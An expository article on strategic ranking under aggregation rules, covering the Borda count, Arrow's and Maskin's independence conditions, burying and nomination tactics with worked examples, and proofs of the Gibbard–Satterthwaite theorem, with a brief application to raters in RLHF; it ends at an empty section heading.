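# Strategic Ranking by Raters When Aggregation Uses Full Rankings

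## Rankings, aggregation rules and the independence condition

Strategic ranking means submitting a ranking that differs from one's real view in order to change a group's decision. It is a topic in social choice theory, the branch of economics and political science that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one judgement. The usual examples are elections, where voters rank candidates, but the same mathematics applies to juries scoring a competition and to the people AI companies pay to compare a language model's answers. A *rater* is anyone whose ranking counts towards the result, and an *option* is anything they rank.

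Under many rules, the group's ranking of two options can depend on where raters place a third. A rater may therefore be able to help x against y by moving z. People have long disagreed about whether a good rule should allow this. Condorcet complained in the eighteenth century that Borda's method relied on irrelevant factors, and since the 1950s the debate has centered on a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

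### Ballots and rules

A *ranking* lists all m options from best to worst, and x ≻ᵢ y means that rater i places x above y. A *profile* consists of one ranking from each of the n raters. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into a result. Economists call a rule that outputs a single winner a *social choice function*, and a rule that outputs a group ranking of all the options a *social welfare function*. The AI alignment paper *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that a group ranking also gives a winner, the option at the top.

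*Plurality* counts only first places. *Majority comparison* takes the options two at a time, and x beats y if more raters rank x above y than y above x. An option that beats every other one is a *Condorcet winner*, but there may not be one. For example, if a third of the raters hold x ≻ y ≻ z, a third y ≻ z ≻ x and a third z ≻ x ≻ y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so each option loses to another.

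The *Borda count* uses the whole ballot. An option earns one point from each rater for every option that the rater places below it:

B(x) = Σᵢ |{z : x ≻ᵢ z}|

Under the Borda count, a first place among m options is therefore worth m − 1 points and a last place is worth nothing. An option x's total score also equals the sum, over every rival z, of the number of raters who place x above z. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives both forms. Because the second form uses only pairwise comparisons, anyone who has all of the raters' comparisons can compute Borda scores without seeing a complete ballot.

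In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), the economist Eric Maskin compares two profiles in which 100 raters rank three options. The profiles differ only in where 45 of the raters put z.

| Profile | 45 raters | 55 raters | Borda scores | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z in the middle | x, z, y | y, x, z | x 145, y 110, z 45 | x, y, z |
| z last | x, y, z | y, x, z | x 145, y 155, z 0 | y, x, z |

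(Maskin awards 3, 2 and 1 points instead of 2, 1 and 0, which adds 100 to every total without changing the order.) With z in the middle, x gets 45 × 2 + 55 × 1 = 145 points and wins. But y has 55 of the 100 first places and beats both x and z in majority comparisons, so plurality and any rule that elects a Condorcet winner would choose y.

### IIA and Arrow's theorem

In both profiles, the 45 prefer x to y and the 55 prefer y to x. Only the position of z changes, but this reverses the Borda ranking of x and y.

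Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that, for any two profiles and any two options x and y, if each rater's ordering of x and y is the same in both profiles, then the group's ordering of x and y is also the same in both.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no rule can satisfy IIA together with three much weaker conditions. *Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to return a group ranking for every possible profile. The *Pareto principle* requires the group to place x above y whenever every rater does. *Non-dictatorship* requires that no single rater's strict preferences always become the group's. In the compact form given in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), Arrow's theorem is that with at least three options and two raters, any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and IIA has a dictator.

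Very few rules in use satisfy IIA, though virtually all satisfy the other three conditions, as Maskin remarks. Majority comparison satisfies IIA, but it returns no ranking on the circular profile, so it fails unrestricted domain.

IIA is desirable because it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with an example using names from the 2016 Republican primaries. Of the voters, 40% rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Under plurality Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters move Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich wins with 60%. No voter has reordered Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies IIA must rank those two in the same order in both cases, and Rubio's presence cannot make Kasich lose to Trump.

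### Strength of preference

The case against IIA is that it discards information. A rater who places z between x and y indicates something about how far apart x and y are, but under IIA the group's ranking of x and y cannot depend on it.

Maskin makes this precise by considering a spectator who knows nothing about a rater's utilities except that any assignment of values to x, y and z is as likely as the same values shuffled. Suppose the values are 10, 6 and 0, and the rater prefers x to y. The gap between x and y is 10 if z lies between them, 4 if z lies below both, and 6 if z lies above both. The gap is largest with z in between for every set of values, and shuffled assignments are equally likely, so the expected gap is also larger when z separates x and y. Maskin adds that the spectator cannot infer anything further without knowing more about the distribution, including from whether z lies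 above both or below both.

Maskin objects to asking raters for their utilities directly because an observer can test a claimed ranking by offering the rater a choice between the options, but no comparable experiment can verify a claimed intensity. Lotteries reveal attitudes to risk rather than intensity of preference. Raters would also have a reason to exaggerate their utilities even when there are only two options.

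I think the inference is reasonable, but it depends on the options being interchangeable, and they may not be. Suppose the set contains y and two near-copies, y′ and y″. One rater ranks x, y′, y″, y and another ranks x, y, y′, y″. Two options separate x from y on the first ballot and none on the second, yet the first rater's preference for x over y is hardly stronger. Maskin defends the assumption by supposing that society picks its rule before anyone knows what the options will be. That fits a constitution better than a list of options that an interested party helped draw up. The inference also assumes honesty, since z's place between x and y is evidence of a wide gap only if the rater sincerely ranks it there.

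### Modified IIA

Maskin's replacement keeps most of IIA but lets the group ranking of two options depend on how many options each rater places between them. For any two profiles and any two options x and y, if each rater ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles, with the same number of options between them, then the group ranking must also put x and y in the same order in both profiles.

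Borda satisfies this *modified IIA*. If a rater places x above y with k options between them, that ballot gives x exactly k + 1 more points than y. The difference between the two Borda scores therefore depends only on the order of x and y on each ballot and the number of options between them. Modified IIA permits the flip in the table above because z moved out from between x and y on 45 ballots.

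Plurality rule violates modified IIA because the group's order of Kasich and Trump changes when Rubio's supporters move him from above both to below both. He is never between them, so modified IIA requires their order to stay the same. Runoff voting and instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places in each round, violate the condition for much the same reason. Modified IIA therefore still rules out this kind of spoiler. Under it, a rater who keeps x above y can affect the group's order of the two only by changing how many options are between them. If the rule also treats all options alike, it doesn't matter which options those are.

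The idea appears earlier in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, which describes an "intensity" version of IIA that Borda satisfies. This version allows the collective ranking of two candidates to depend on how many options voters rank between them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) argues that IIA makes a planner ignore valuable context, and proposes keeping independence only for options that are comparable in a technical sense. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) discusses Independence of Irrelevant Defeats, a condition on rules that choose a winner from majority margins. Under this condition, changing a margin that involves neither A nor B must not shift the win from A to B. Several Condorcet methods satisfy it, and so does Borda, because such a change doesn't affect the scores of A and B.

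### Which rules satisfy modified IIA?

By Maskin's theorem, a rule satisfies seven conditions if and only if it is the Borda count. These conditions imply Pareto and non-dictatorship. If any one of the seven is dropped, some other rule satisfies the remaining six. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) gives such a rule for the case where ranking consistency is dropped.

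| Condition | What it requires | A rule that meets the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | A group ranking for every profile | Majority comparison |
| Modified IIA | Only order and gap may affect how the group ranks a pair | Instant runoff |
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots between raters changes nothing | Borda with unequal weights for raters |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the options relabels the group ranking and does nothing else | Borda with bonus points for one option |
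| Positive responsiveness | If x rises against y on some ballots, x does not fall against y in the group ranking, and a tie between them breaks in x's favour | A permanent tie among all options |
| Ranking consistency | If separate bodies of raters each arrive at the same strict group ranking, its top option is also top for all of them combined | Gendler's rule, for three options |
| Continuity | A strict group preference survives a small enough change in the shares of raters holding each ranking | Borda, altered at one tied profile and its relabellings |

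The circular profile shows how the conditions force Borda's arithmetic. A third of the raters hold x ≻ y ≻ z, a third y ≻ z ≻ x and a third z ≻ x ≻ y. Relabelling x as y, y as z and z as x changes only who holds which ballot. If the rule put x above y, neutrality and anonymity would therefore require it to put y above z and z above x, which is impossible in a ranking. The same argument rules out y above x, so x and y tie. Two thirds of the raters place x one step above y, and one third place y two steps above x. By modified IIA, the tie persists however the two thirds divide between x ≻ y ≻ z and z ≻ x ≻ y. For the remaining profiles built from these three rankings, positive responsiveness puts x ahead when more than two thirds prefer it to y, and y ahead when fewer do. One two-step preference thus offsets two one-step preferences, as in Borda's count. Maskin handles general profiles by breaking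 them into symmetric pieces of this kind and recombining the pieces using ranking consistency and continuity.

Borda had earlier axiomatic support from Young in 1974 and from Nitzan and Rubinstein in 1981. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out their conditions. The central one is consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of raters agree on a comparison, the combined group must agree too. Maskin objects that consistency is very strong. Together with unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, it already limits the choice to scoring rules, which award fixed points for each place on the ballot. Ranking consistency is much weaker, and instant runoff satisfies it.

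With three options, Maskin's theorem needs this condition. Gendler shows this with a rule that divides the raters into two camps by the cyclic order of their rankings. One camp holds x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x or z ≻ x ≻ y, and the other holds the three reversed rankings. The rule computes Borda scores within each camp, multiplies them by 2 plus the camp's share of all raters, and adds the results, so the larger camp has more than proportional weight. The rule satisfies modified IIA because the order of any two options and the number of steps between them identify a rater's camp. For example, everyone who places x one step above y, or y two steps above x, belongs to the first camp.

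Gendler gives a case with 31 raters. Nineteen place x one step above y, four place y one step above x, and eight place y two steps above x. Borda puts y ahead by one point, since 19 − 4 − 16 = −1. Under Gendler's rule, the 19 and the eight form a camp of 27 that favours x by 19 − 16 = 3 points with weight 2 + 27/31, and the camp of four favours y by 4 points with weight 2 + 4/31. This puts x ahead by 3/31. The rule satisfies every condition in the table except ranking consistency. It fails that condition because its weights depend on the camps' shares, which can change when bodies of raters merge.

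These exceptions disappear once there is a fourth option. Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more options and any finite number of raters, the only rules satisfying unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its reverse, and the rule that always declares a tie. The result no longer requires ranking consistency or Maskin's assumption of a continuum of raters. Adding Pareto leaves only the Borda count. So if Borda proves easy to manipulate, a designer cannot switch to another rule without giving up at least one of these five conditions.

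The discussion above concerns rules that output a group ranking. For rules that output only a winner, Stanford adapts modified IIA as follows. If each rater places y and y′ in the same order and with the same gap in two profiles, the rule must not choose y in one profile and y′ in the other. Maskin gave a matching characterisation for a restricted class of rules in an earlier draft, and leaves the general case open.

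### Sincere and strategic ballots

A ballot is *sincere* if it reports the rater's true ranking, and *strategic* if it departs from that ranking to get a result the rater prefers. Suppose the 45 raters in the first example hold x ≻ y ≻ z. If they vote sincerely, y wins, but if they submit x ≻ z ≻ y, their favourite, x, wins. This tactic is called burying.

A rule that outputs a winner is *strategyproof* if no single rater can ever get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking. In symbols, f(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) is the winner when rater i reports ≻ᵢ and everyone else reports ≻₋ᵢ. Then f is strategyproof if, for every rater i, every ranking ≻ᵢ that i might hold, every alternative ballot ≻′ᵢ and every ≻₋ᵢ, rater i does not rank f(≻′ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) above f(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ). Because this must hold for everything the others might report, a rater does not need to guess what they will do. Majority voting between two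 options is strategyproof, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that very few rules are when there are three or more options.

### Raters of AI outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's comparisons. The developer has the model write two or more responses to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. From many such comparisons the developer fits a *reward model*, a learned function r that gives any response a score. The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response a beats response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

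P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Raters often disagree about which response is better, and the fitting step is an aggregation rule because it combines their comparisons into one score per response. Stanford also warns that raters may annotate strategically if they expect certain patterns of answers to benefit them.

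## How burying a rival changes the result under Borda scoring

Under the Borda count, a rater who wants A to beat B can rank A first and help A further by burying B, which means moving B to the bottom of the ballot whatever they really think of it.

### The gain from one buried rival

A rater who honestly ranks A first and B second among m options gives A m − 1 points and B m − 2, so A leads by one point on that ballot. If the rater moves B to last place, B gets no points and A's lead grows to m − 1, a gain of m − 2. A coalition of c such raters gains c(m − 2) points for A against B. If B would have beaten A by L points on honest ballots, the coalition puts A ahead when c(m − 2) is greater than L. With two options the gain is zero, because B is already last. With three options it is 1 point per rater, and with ten it is 8.

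Suppose 100 raters rank four options, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points going to first through fourth place. Of these raters, 52 honestly rank them B, A, C, D and 48 honestly rank them A, B, C, D. A gets 52 × 2 + 48 × 3 = 248 points and B gets 52 × 3 + 48 × 2 = 252, so B wins by 4. If one of the 48 reports A, C, D, B instead, B loses 2 points and C and D gain one each. If two raters do this, A and B tie at 248, and if three do, B drops to 246 and A wins.

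| Who buries | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 248 | 252 | 100 | 0 | B |
| 3 of the 48 bury B | 248 | 246 | 103 | 3 | A |
| All 48 bury B | 248 | 156 | 148 | 48 | A |
| All 48 bury B and all 52 bury A | 144 | 156 | 200 | 100 | C |

In every row, 52 of the 100 ballots place B above A. With three buriers, A wins with 248 points, the same score it had when it lost on honest ballots.

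In the last row, the 52 raters report B, C, D, A and the 48 report A, C, D, B. B now gets points only from its 52 first places, for a total of 156, and A only from its 48, for a total of 144. C is second on all 100 ballots, so it gets 200 points and wins, although it is third in every rater's honest ranking.

### Moving options into the gap

The three buriers kept A and B in the same order and changed only the number of options between them. Modified IIA allows the result between A and B to depend on both that order and that number, but on nothing else in the ballots. The honest ballot has no options between A and B, while the burying ballot has all m − 2 others there. Each adds one point to A's lead, which accounts for the whole gain.

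A rater who reports A, C, B, D puts only C between A and B. This gains A 1 point against B, so A would need five such raters instead of three. A rater who reports A, B, D, C gains A nothing against B, because swapping C and D leaves the scores of A and B unchanged.

The difference between two candidates' Borda scores depends only on the competitors ranked between them. Pierre Daunou, a French historian and statesman, came close to identifying this in a report on voting published in 1803. He objected that Borda's result for two candidates varies with the number of their competitors and with whether those competitors rank "before, after or between" the two, in the translation given by the Mathematical Association of America.

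A rater may honestly prefer other options to both frontrunners. Electowiki's *Borda count* advises raters to rank their preferred frontrunner first and the other last if they want the most influence over which of the two wins. Suppose a rater's honest ranking of six options is P, Q, A, B, R, S, and A and B are the frontrunners. Reporting A, P, Q, R, S, B raises A by two places and lowers B by two, so A's lead over B on that ballot goes from 1 point to 5. The rater buries B by lowering it, and compromises by raising A above P and Q, which the rater likes better.

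Options that nobody wants also make burying more powerful. If the 100-rater example had three more options, and honest ballots all ranked them below the original four, B would still lead A by 4 points on those ballots. But m would be 7, so each burier would cut B's lead by 5 points instead of 2, and a single rater could make A the winner.

### What a burier has to know

Burying B helps only if A is close enough to B to overtake it and the options raised in B's place are too far behind to win. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, turns these requirements into a decision rule for three options. Call the rater's best, second and worst options 1, 2 and 3, with utilities U₁, U₂ and U₃. Let p₁₂ be the rater's estimate of the chance that option 1 outscores option 2, and define p₁₃ and p₂₃ in the same way. The rater weighs an expected gain from reporting 1, 3,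 2 against an expected loss:

Gain = [1 − 2|p₁₂ − ½|] × (U₁ − U₂)

Loss = (1 − p₁₃)(1 − p₂₃) × [p₁₂(U₁ − U₃) + (1 − p₁₂)(U₂ − U₃)]

The gain from burying option 2 is largest when options 1 and 2 are tied and the rater much prefers 1. The expected loss is the probability that option 3 beats both others, multiplied by how much worse that result would be for the rater. A rater buries option 2 when the gain exceeds the loss by more than a threshold, which is lower when raters are more willing to vote strategically.

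Lehtinen gives the example of a rater with utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 who puts p₁₂ at 0.7, p₁₃ at 0.8 and p₂₃ at 0.7. The gain is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.0408. The difference is 0.1992, so with a threshold of zero the rater buries. Lehtinen prints 0.1824, which leaves out one factor in the loss, but the decision is the same. The formula multiplies the chances that option 3 beats each of the others as if they were independent, which they probably aren't, because a strong showing by option 3 would put it ahead of both. But even if option 3 beat option 2 every time it beat option 1, the loss would be 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136, and burying would still look worthwhile.

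A ballot that buries a rival can elect the rater's worst option if the rater has misjudged the race. In the model, raters judge the race from noisy signals, such as opinion polls, about how everyone else honestly ranks the options. They don't account for other raters burying rivals too.

Such estimates would give the 48 supporters of A in the 100-rater example good reason to bury B, because A and B are only 4 points apart and C is about 150 points behind both. The 52 supporters of B, seeing the same poll, would have the same reason to bury A. If all 100 raters bury their favorite's rival, C wins.

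### When burying backfires

Burying can go wrong even when only one camp tries it. When the French naval officer and mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his method in 1784, he illustrated it with 21 voters and three candidates. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates the example. One voter ranks A, B, C, seven rank A, C, B, seven rank B, C, A, and six rank C, B, A. Plurality elects A with eight first places. The Borda scores are 16 for A, 21 for B and 26 for C, so C wins. (Borda counted 3, 2 and 1 points, which adds 21 to each total.)

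B's seven supporters, who rank C second, cannot make B the sole winner by burying C, however many of them do it, even though C leads B by only 5 points. Each of them who reports B, A, C moves a point from C to A. Five buriers produce a three-way tie at 21. With six, A, the option these voters like least, wins with 22 points, and with all seven it wins with 23. The seven voters who hold A, C, B also gain nothing by burying C. If three or more of them report A, B, C, they elect B, their last choice.

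When equal numbers of raters in each camp bury their rival, the gap between A and B stays the same, and C wins only if many raters do it. In the 100-rater example, if k raters on each side bury, A and B each lose 2k points and C gains 2k. B stays 4 points ahead of A, and C first overtakes B at k = 39, with 178 points to B's 174. If all 48 supporters of A bury B, C wins only if at least 34 of the 52 raters on the other side bury A.

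It also requires both camps to raise the same option. A rater who drops the rival to last place and changes nothing else will rank C second, because everyone honestly prefers C to D. If the 52 instead report B, D, C, A while the 48 report A, C, D, B, the scores are 144 for A, 156 for B, 148 for C and 152 for D, and B wins. So the camps can protect themselves by raising different options, but only if they know what the other camp is choosing.

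Once everyone is burying and C is winning, either camp could get a result it prefers by returning to honest ballots. If the 48 did so, B would win with 252 points, and they prefer B to C. If the 52 did so instead, A would win with 248, and they prefer A to C. But each camp would rather the other switched, because the camp that switches makes the other's favourite the winner.

Burying can leave the group better off. Lehtinen simulated votes by 201 raters on three options, and the option with the highest total utility won more often when raters voted strategically than when they voted sincerely. This happens because raters are most willing to bury a second choice they barely like, so an option with lukewarm support loses more points than one with warm support. The result then reflects strength of feeling, which sincere rankings leave out. The benefit persisted when only some kinds of rater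 voted strategically and when their information was unreliable.

However, these simulations provide little evidence about the danger in the 100-rater example. Lehtinen drew each rater's ranking at random from the six possible ones, with equal probability, so the options had similar support and the raters would almost never all put the same option near the bottom. He also left out coalitions and the addition of new options. And the result isn't an argument for Borda in particular, since he found that strategic voting raises total utility under most common rules.

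### Compromising

Burying means ranking a strong rival lower, while compromising means giving up on a favourite that cannot win and raising an acceptable option to stop a worse one. In Lehtinen's model, compromising makes sense when the rater's favourite is likely to lose to both other options, the second and worst options are about evenly matched, and the rater likes the second option well.

Suppose two raters truly rank the candidates A, B, C and three truly rank them C, B, A. C wins with 6 points, against 5 for B and 4 for A. If the first two raters instead report B, A, C, then B's score rises to 7 and B wins. These two raters still rank B above C and have only moved A between them, so modified IIA allows this change for the same reason it allows burying.

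A rater who compromises by raising their second choice to first gains one point against the option they fear, however many options there are. A rater whose top two options are the frontrunners can bury the rival by moving it from second place to last, which gains m − 2 points when there are m options. Burying therefore gains more than compromising when there are more than three options.

### Strategic nomination

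Adding options to the list can also put something between A and B, even when every voter ranks honestly. A set of lecture slides, the University of Fribourg's *La pensée politique francophone*, has an example with 21 voters, of whom 13 prefer A to B and 8 prefer B to A. With only these two on the list, A wins by 13 points to 8. When C is added, the 13 rank A, B, C and the 8 rank B, C, A, so the scores become 26 for A, 29 for B and 8 for C. B now wins, although C comes last and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

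The slides also show how burying can produce the same final ballots. This time C is on the list from the start, and the 8 honestly rank the options B, A, C. If they reported that ranking, A would beat B by 34 points to 29. Instead they report B, C, A, and A falls to 26. Anyone who sees only the ballots cannot tell whether the 8 buried A or honestly prefer C to A.

The most effective addition is a near-copy of one's own favourite. In the 100-rater example, suppose A's supporters nominate A′, which every rater places directly below A. The 52 now rank the options B, A, A′, C, D, and the 48 rank them A, A′, B, C, D. With 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the five places, A has 348 and B has 304. Adding A′ has turned A's 4-point deficit into a 44-point lead, although every rater ranked honestly. B's supporters can respond by nominating B′, which puts B ahead again, 404 to 396. With j copies of B and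 k copies of A, B's lead is 52(j + 1) − 48(k + 1), so either camp can win by adding enough copies.

In *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that this sort of weakness disqualifies the method. He grants that any nontrivial voting system will sometimes encourage insincere voting, but claims that Borda is so open to strategic manipulation that it would be completely unworkable without restrictions on candidacy. The arithmetic of copies supports him, but if someone with no stake in the result draws up the list of candidates, neither camp can add copies, although raters can still bury a rival.

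### Plurality and Condorcet methods

Burying has no effect under plurality because only first places count. A rater who ranks A first gains nothing by moving B from second place to last. In the 100-rater example, B wins by 52 first places to 48, and A's supporters cannot change that.

Compromising, by contrast, is the natural tactic under plurality. In Maskin's example from the Republican primaries, Rubio's supporters compromise by putting Kasich first to stop Trump.

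Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head, when there is one. They count only which of two options a ballot ranks higher, not how far apart it ranks them, so burying B fails in the 100-rater example. Even if all 48 supporters of A put B last, B still beats each of the others by at least 52 to 48. Burying can work when the Condorcet winner lacks a majority of first places, because the buriers can then make it lose head to head to a third option.

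Suppose 45 raters prefer A to B to C, 30 prefer B to A to C, and 25 prefer C to B to A. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25. If the 45 raters bury B by reporting A, C, B, then C beats B by 70 to 30. A still beats C by 75 to 25 and B still beats A, so the three options form a cycle with no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method then needs a second rule to choose among them. A common one, minimax, elects the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. A's only defeat is by 55 to 45, so the 45 raters get their first choice.

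Electing A by burying B takes more raters under minimax than under Borda. Minimax elects A only if B's defeat by C is worse than A's defeat by B, which requires 31 of A's 45 supporters to bury B. Under Borda, the honest ballots give A 120 points, B 130 and C 50, so 11 are enough. Burying can backfire under Condorcet methods too. If all 45 bury B and the 30 supporters of B respond by reporting B, C, A, then C beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 70 to 30. C becomes the Condorcet winner on the reported ballots, although 75 of the 100 raters honestly rank it last.

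### Borda's reply

Borda supposedly responded to the complaint about burying by saying, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." The evidence is indirect. Lehtinen takes the remark from Duncan Black's 1958 book on committees and elections, and the MAA takes it from Jean Mascart's 1919 biography of Borda. The MAA says Borda was responding to the observation that voters could rank their favourite's strongest competitor last even if they didn't think that competitor was the worst. The University of Fribourg gives a French version, in which he says his ballot is made only for "honnêtes gens".

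It isn't clear whom Borda was answering with the remark. He presented his method to the French Academy of Sciences in *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, published in 1784, and according to the Academy's notice, he had developed the idea in a memoir of 1770. Condorcet criticised the method in print in 1785 without naming Borda, and historians have found no written response from Borda, according to MAA. Daunou's report cannot have prompted the remark, because Borda died in February 1799 and Daunou presented the report in 1801.

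According to the MAA, the Academy adopted Borda's method for membership elections in 1795 on Daunou's recommendation, and Napoleon, who had become a member under it, asked for a review in 1800. In his review, Daunou opposed the method. In a passage that the University of Fribourg quotes, he wrote that its use at the National Institute, the Academy's successor, had revealed how voters could abuse it. They could favour their candidate by ranking him first, which Daunou thought fair, but also by deliberately putting his strongest competitors at the end of the list.

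Accounts differ on what the Institute did next. Royal Holloway's *Jean-Charles de Borda*, relying on Mascart, dates the method's adoption to about year VI of the Revolutionary calendar (1797–98) and reports that the Academy had apparently abandoned it by year VIII, under Bonaparte's influence. According to MAA, the Institute kept using the method for some elections after Daunou's report and used other methods for the rest.

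## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Raters can gain by burying under the Borda count and minimax, and by compromising under plurality. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under every rule that picks one winner from three or more options, a rater can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless a single rater decides the result alone. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961. Allan Gibbard published a proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite independently gave another in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974), which appeared in a journal in 1975.

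### The theorem

The theorem applies to rules that take a strict ranking of the m options from each of n raters and meet four conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always produce the same winner.
- It returns exactly one winner, never a tie.
- At least three options are attainable, meaning that each of them wins on some profile.
- Raters may hold and submit any of the m! possible rankings.

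A rule that meets these conditions is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial. Under a dictatorial rule, the winner is always the attainable option that one particular rater ranks highest.

Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, state the theorem for rules under which every option can win. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a more general version that requires only three options that can win. A designer cannot avoid this version by adding options that never win.

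Dictatorial rules are strategyproof because the dictator gets their favourite by voting honestly and nobody else's ballot affects the result. Other strategyproof rules exist only where one of the four conditions fails. For example, a majority vote between two options fixed in advance is strategyproof, but only those two options are attainable. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategyproof, but it is not deterministic. If the options lie on a line and every rater prefers options closer to their own favourite, electing the median favourite is strategyproof, but many rankings are then impossible.

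### A proof for three raters and three options

Singh and de Raaij prove the harder direction for neutral rules, starting from rankings that form a cycle. With three raters and three options, a version of their argument works without neutrality. It uses two facts about any strategyproof rule under which every option can win.

The first fact is *strong monotonicity*. If x wins and one rater changes their ballot so that every option that was below x stays below x, then x still wins. Suppose instead that the change made another option w win. If the old ballot had w above x, a rater who sincerely held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot had w below x, then so does the new one, and a rater who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. Either case contradicts strategyproofness. Repeating the argument one rater at a time covers changes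 to several ballots.

The second is the Pareto principle: if every rater places a above b, then b does not win. Suppose b did win, and every rater then moved a to first place and b to second, with the remaining options in some fixed order. Everything that was below b is still below it, so b still wins. But a also wins on some profile, and it still wins after the same change to that profile. Both changes produce the same ballots, so a and b would both have to win, which is impossible.

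Now take the circular profile, on which each option is one rater's favourite. Suppose x wins. (If y or z wins, the same steps apply with the raters' roles exchanged.)

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Why x wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | y, z, x | z, x, y | By supposition |
| x, z, y | z, x, y | z, x, y | Strong monotonicity |
| x, z, y | z, y, x | z, x, y | Pareto excludes y, and if z won, rater 2 would have gained by making this change |
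| x, z, y | z, y, x | z, y, x | Pareto excludes y, and if z won, rater 3 would have gained by making this change |

In the last row, rater 1 puts x first, both other raters put it last, and x wins. No option is below x on the other two ballots, so by strong monotonicity, x still wins however those raters change their ballots. Therefore x wins whenever rater 1 puts it first.

Rater 1 can also make y win. Suppose rater 1 submits y, x, z and the others submit z, y, x. Everyone ranks y above x, so Pareto rules out x. z cannot win either, because rater 1 ranks z last and could make x win by ranking x first. So y wins, and it still wins if rater 1 submits y, z, x. The other two raters can then switch, one at a time, to z, x, y, which puts y last. After each switch, Pareto rules out x because everyone ranks z above x, and z cannot win because the rater who switched would have gained by doing so.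 So y wins even when rater 1 ranks it first and the others rank it last, and by strong monotonicity it wins whenever rater 1 ranks it first. The same argument with y and z exchanged shows that z wins whenever rater 1 ranks it first, so rater 1 is a dictator.

Singh and de Raaij's example has four raters and five options, and the first rater's ballot never changes. The Pareto condition then fails to exclude one of the options. Raising another option to second place on that ballot, as in the second row of the table, fixes the proof.

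Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the theorem for any number of raters using *blocking coalitions*. A group of raters is blocking if no option can win when the whole group places some other option above it. All the raters together form a blocking coalition, and for any group, either it or the raters outside it are blocking, but not both. The main step is to show that if C and D are blocking, so is their overlap. Suppose it isn't. Then the raters outside the overlap are blocking. Give the overlap the ranking x, y, z, the rest of D the ranking y, z, x, the rest of C the ranking z, x, y, and everyone else z, y, x, with any further options below these three. All of C places x above y, all of D places y above z, and everyone outside the overlap places z above x. So none of the three can win, and Pareto excludes all other options. But some option must win, so the overlap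 must be blocking. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a blocking coalition of one rater, who is a dictator.

### Why strategyproofness requires independence

Many proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem use Arrow's theorem. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) describes how these proofs build a group ranking from a rule that only picks winners. The group ranks x above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each rater's order of the two unchanged. Pareto ensures that either x or y wins, and strong monotonicity ensures that the order of the other options doesn't affect which one. The comparison therefore depends only on how each rater orders x and y, so it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). After checking that these comparisons form a ranking, one can apply Arrow's theorem to show that some rater is a dictator.

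According to Eichinger's (2009) slides, also titled *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, Satterthwaite showed that constructing a strategyproof voting procedure is equivalent to constructing a rule for group rankings that satisfies IIA, citizens' sovereignty and non-negative response. Citizens' sovereignty forbids fixing the group's order of two options in advance. Non-negative response requires that an option never falls in the group ranking because a rater raises it.

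When the option at the top of the group ranking wins, IIA and non-negative response together prevent manipulation. Suppose x wins on honest ballots and rater i prefers y to x. If i submits a different ballot that still ranks y above x, the group still ranks x above y by IIA. If i's new ballot ranks x above y, the group still ranks x above y by non-negative response. So i cannot make y win with any ballot.

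If modified IIA replaces IIA, the first case no longer holds, because rater i can bury x. Non-negative response does not prevent this, because i has not changed the order of x and y. Maskin's weakening of IIA therefore avoids Arrow's dictator but still allows manipulation. More generally, Grossi shows that when a rule picks a single winner, every violation of independence lets some rater gain by misreporting.

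Satterthwaite saw the correspondence as a new justification for Arrow's conditions. Eichinger asks how this bears on the arguments against IIA. Maskin objected that IIA discards evidence about strength of preference, but the correspondence implies that raters can falsify that evidence if it is kept. This is still a weak reason to insist on IIA, because Arrow's theorem means that a designer who rejects dictatorship has to give up strategyproofness whether or not they find Maskin's objection convincing.

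### How often, how much and how easily

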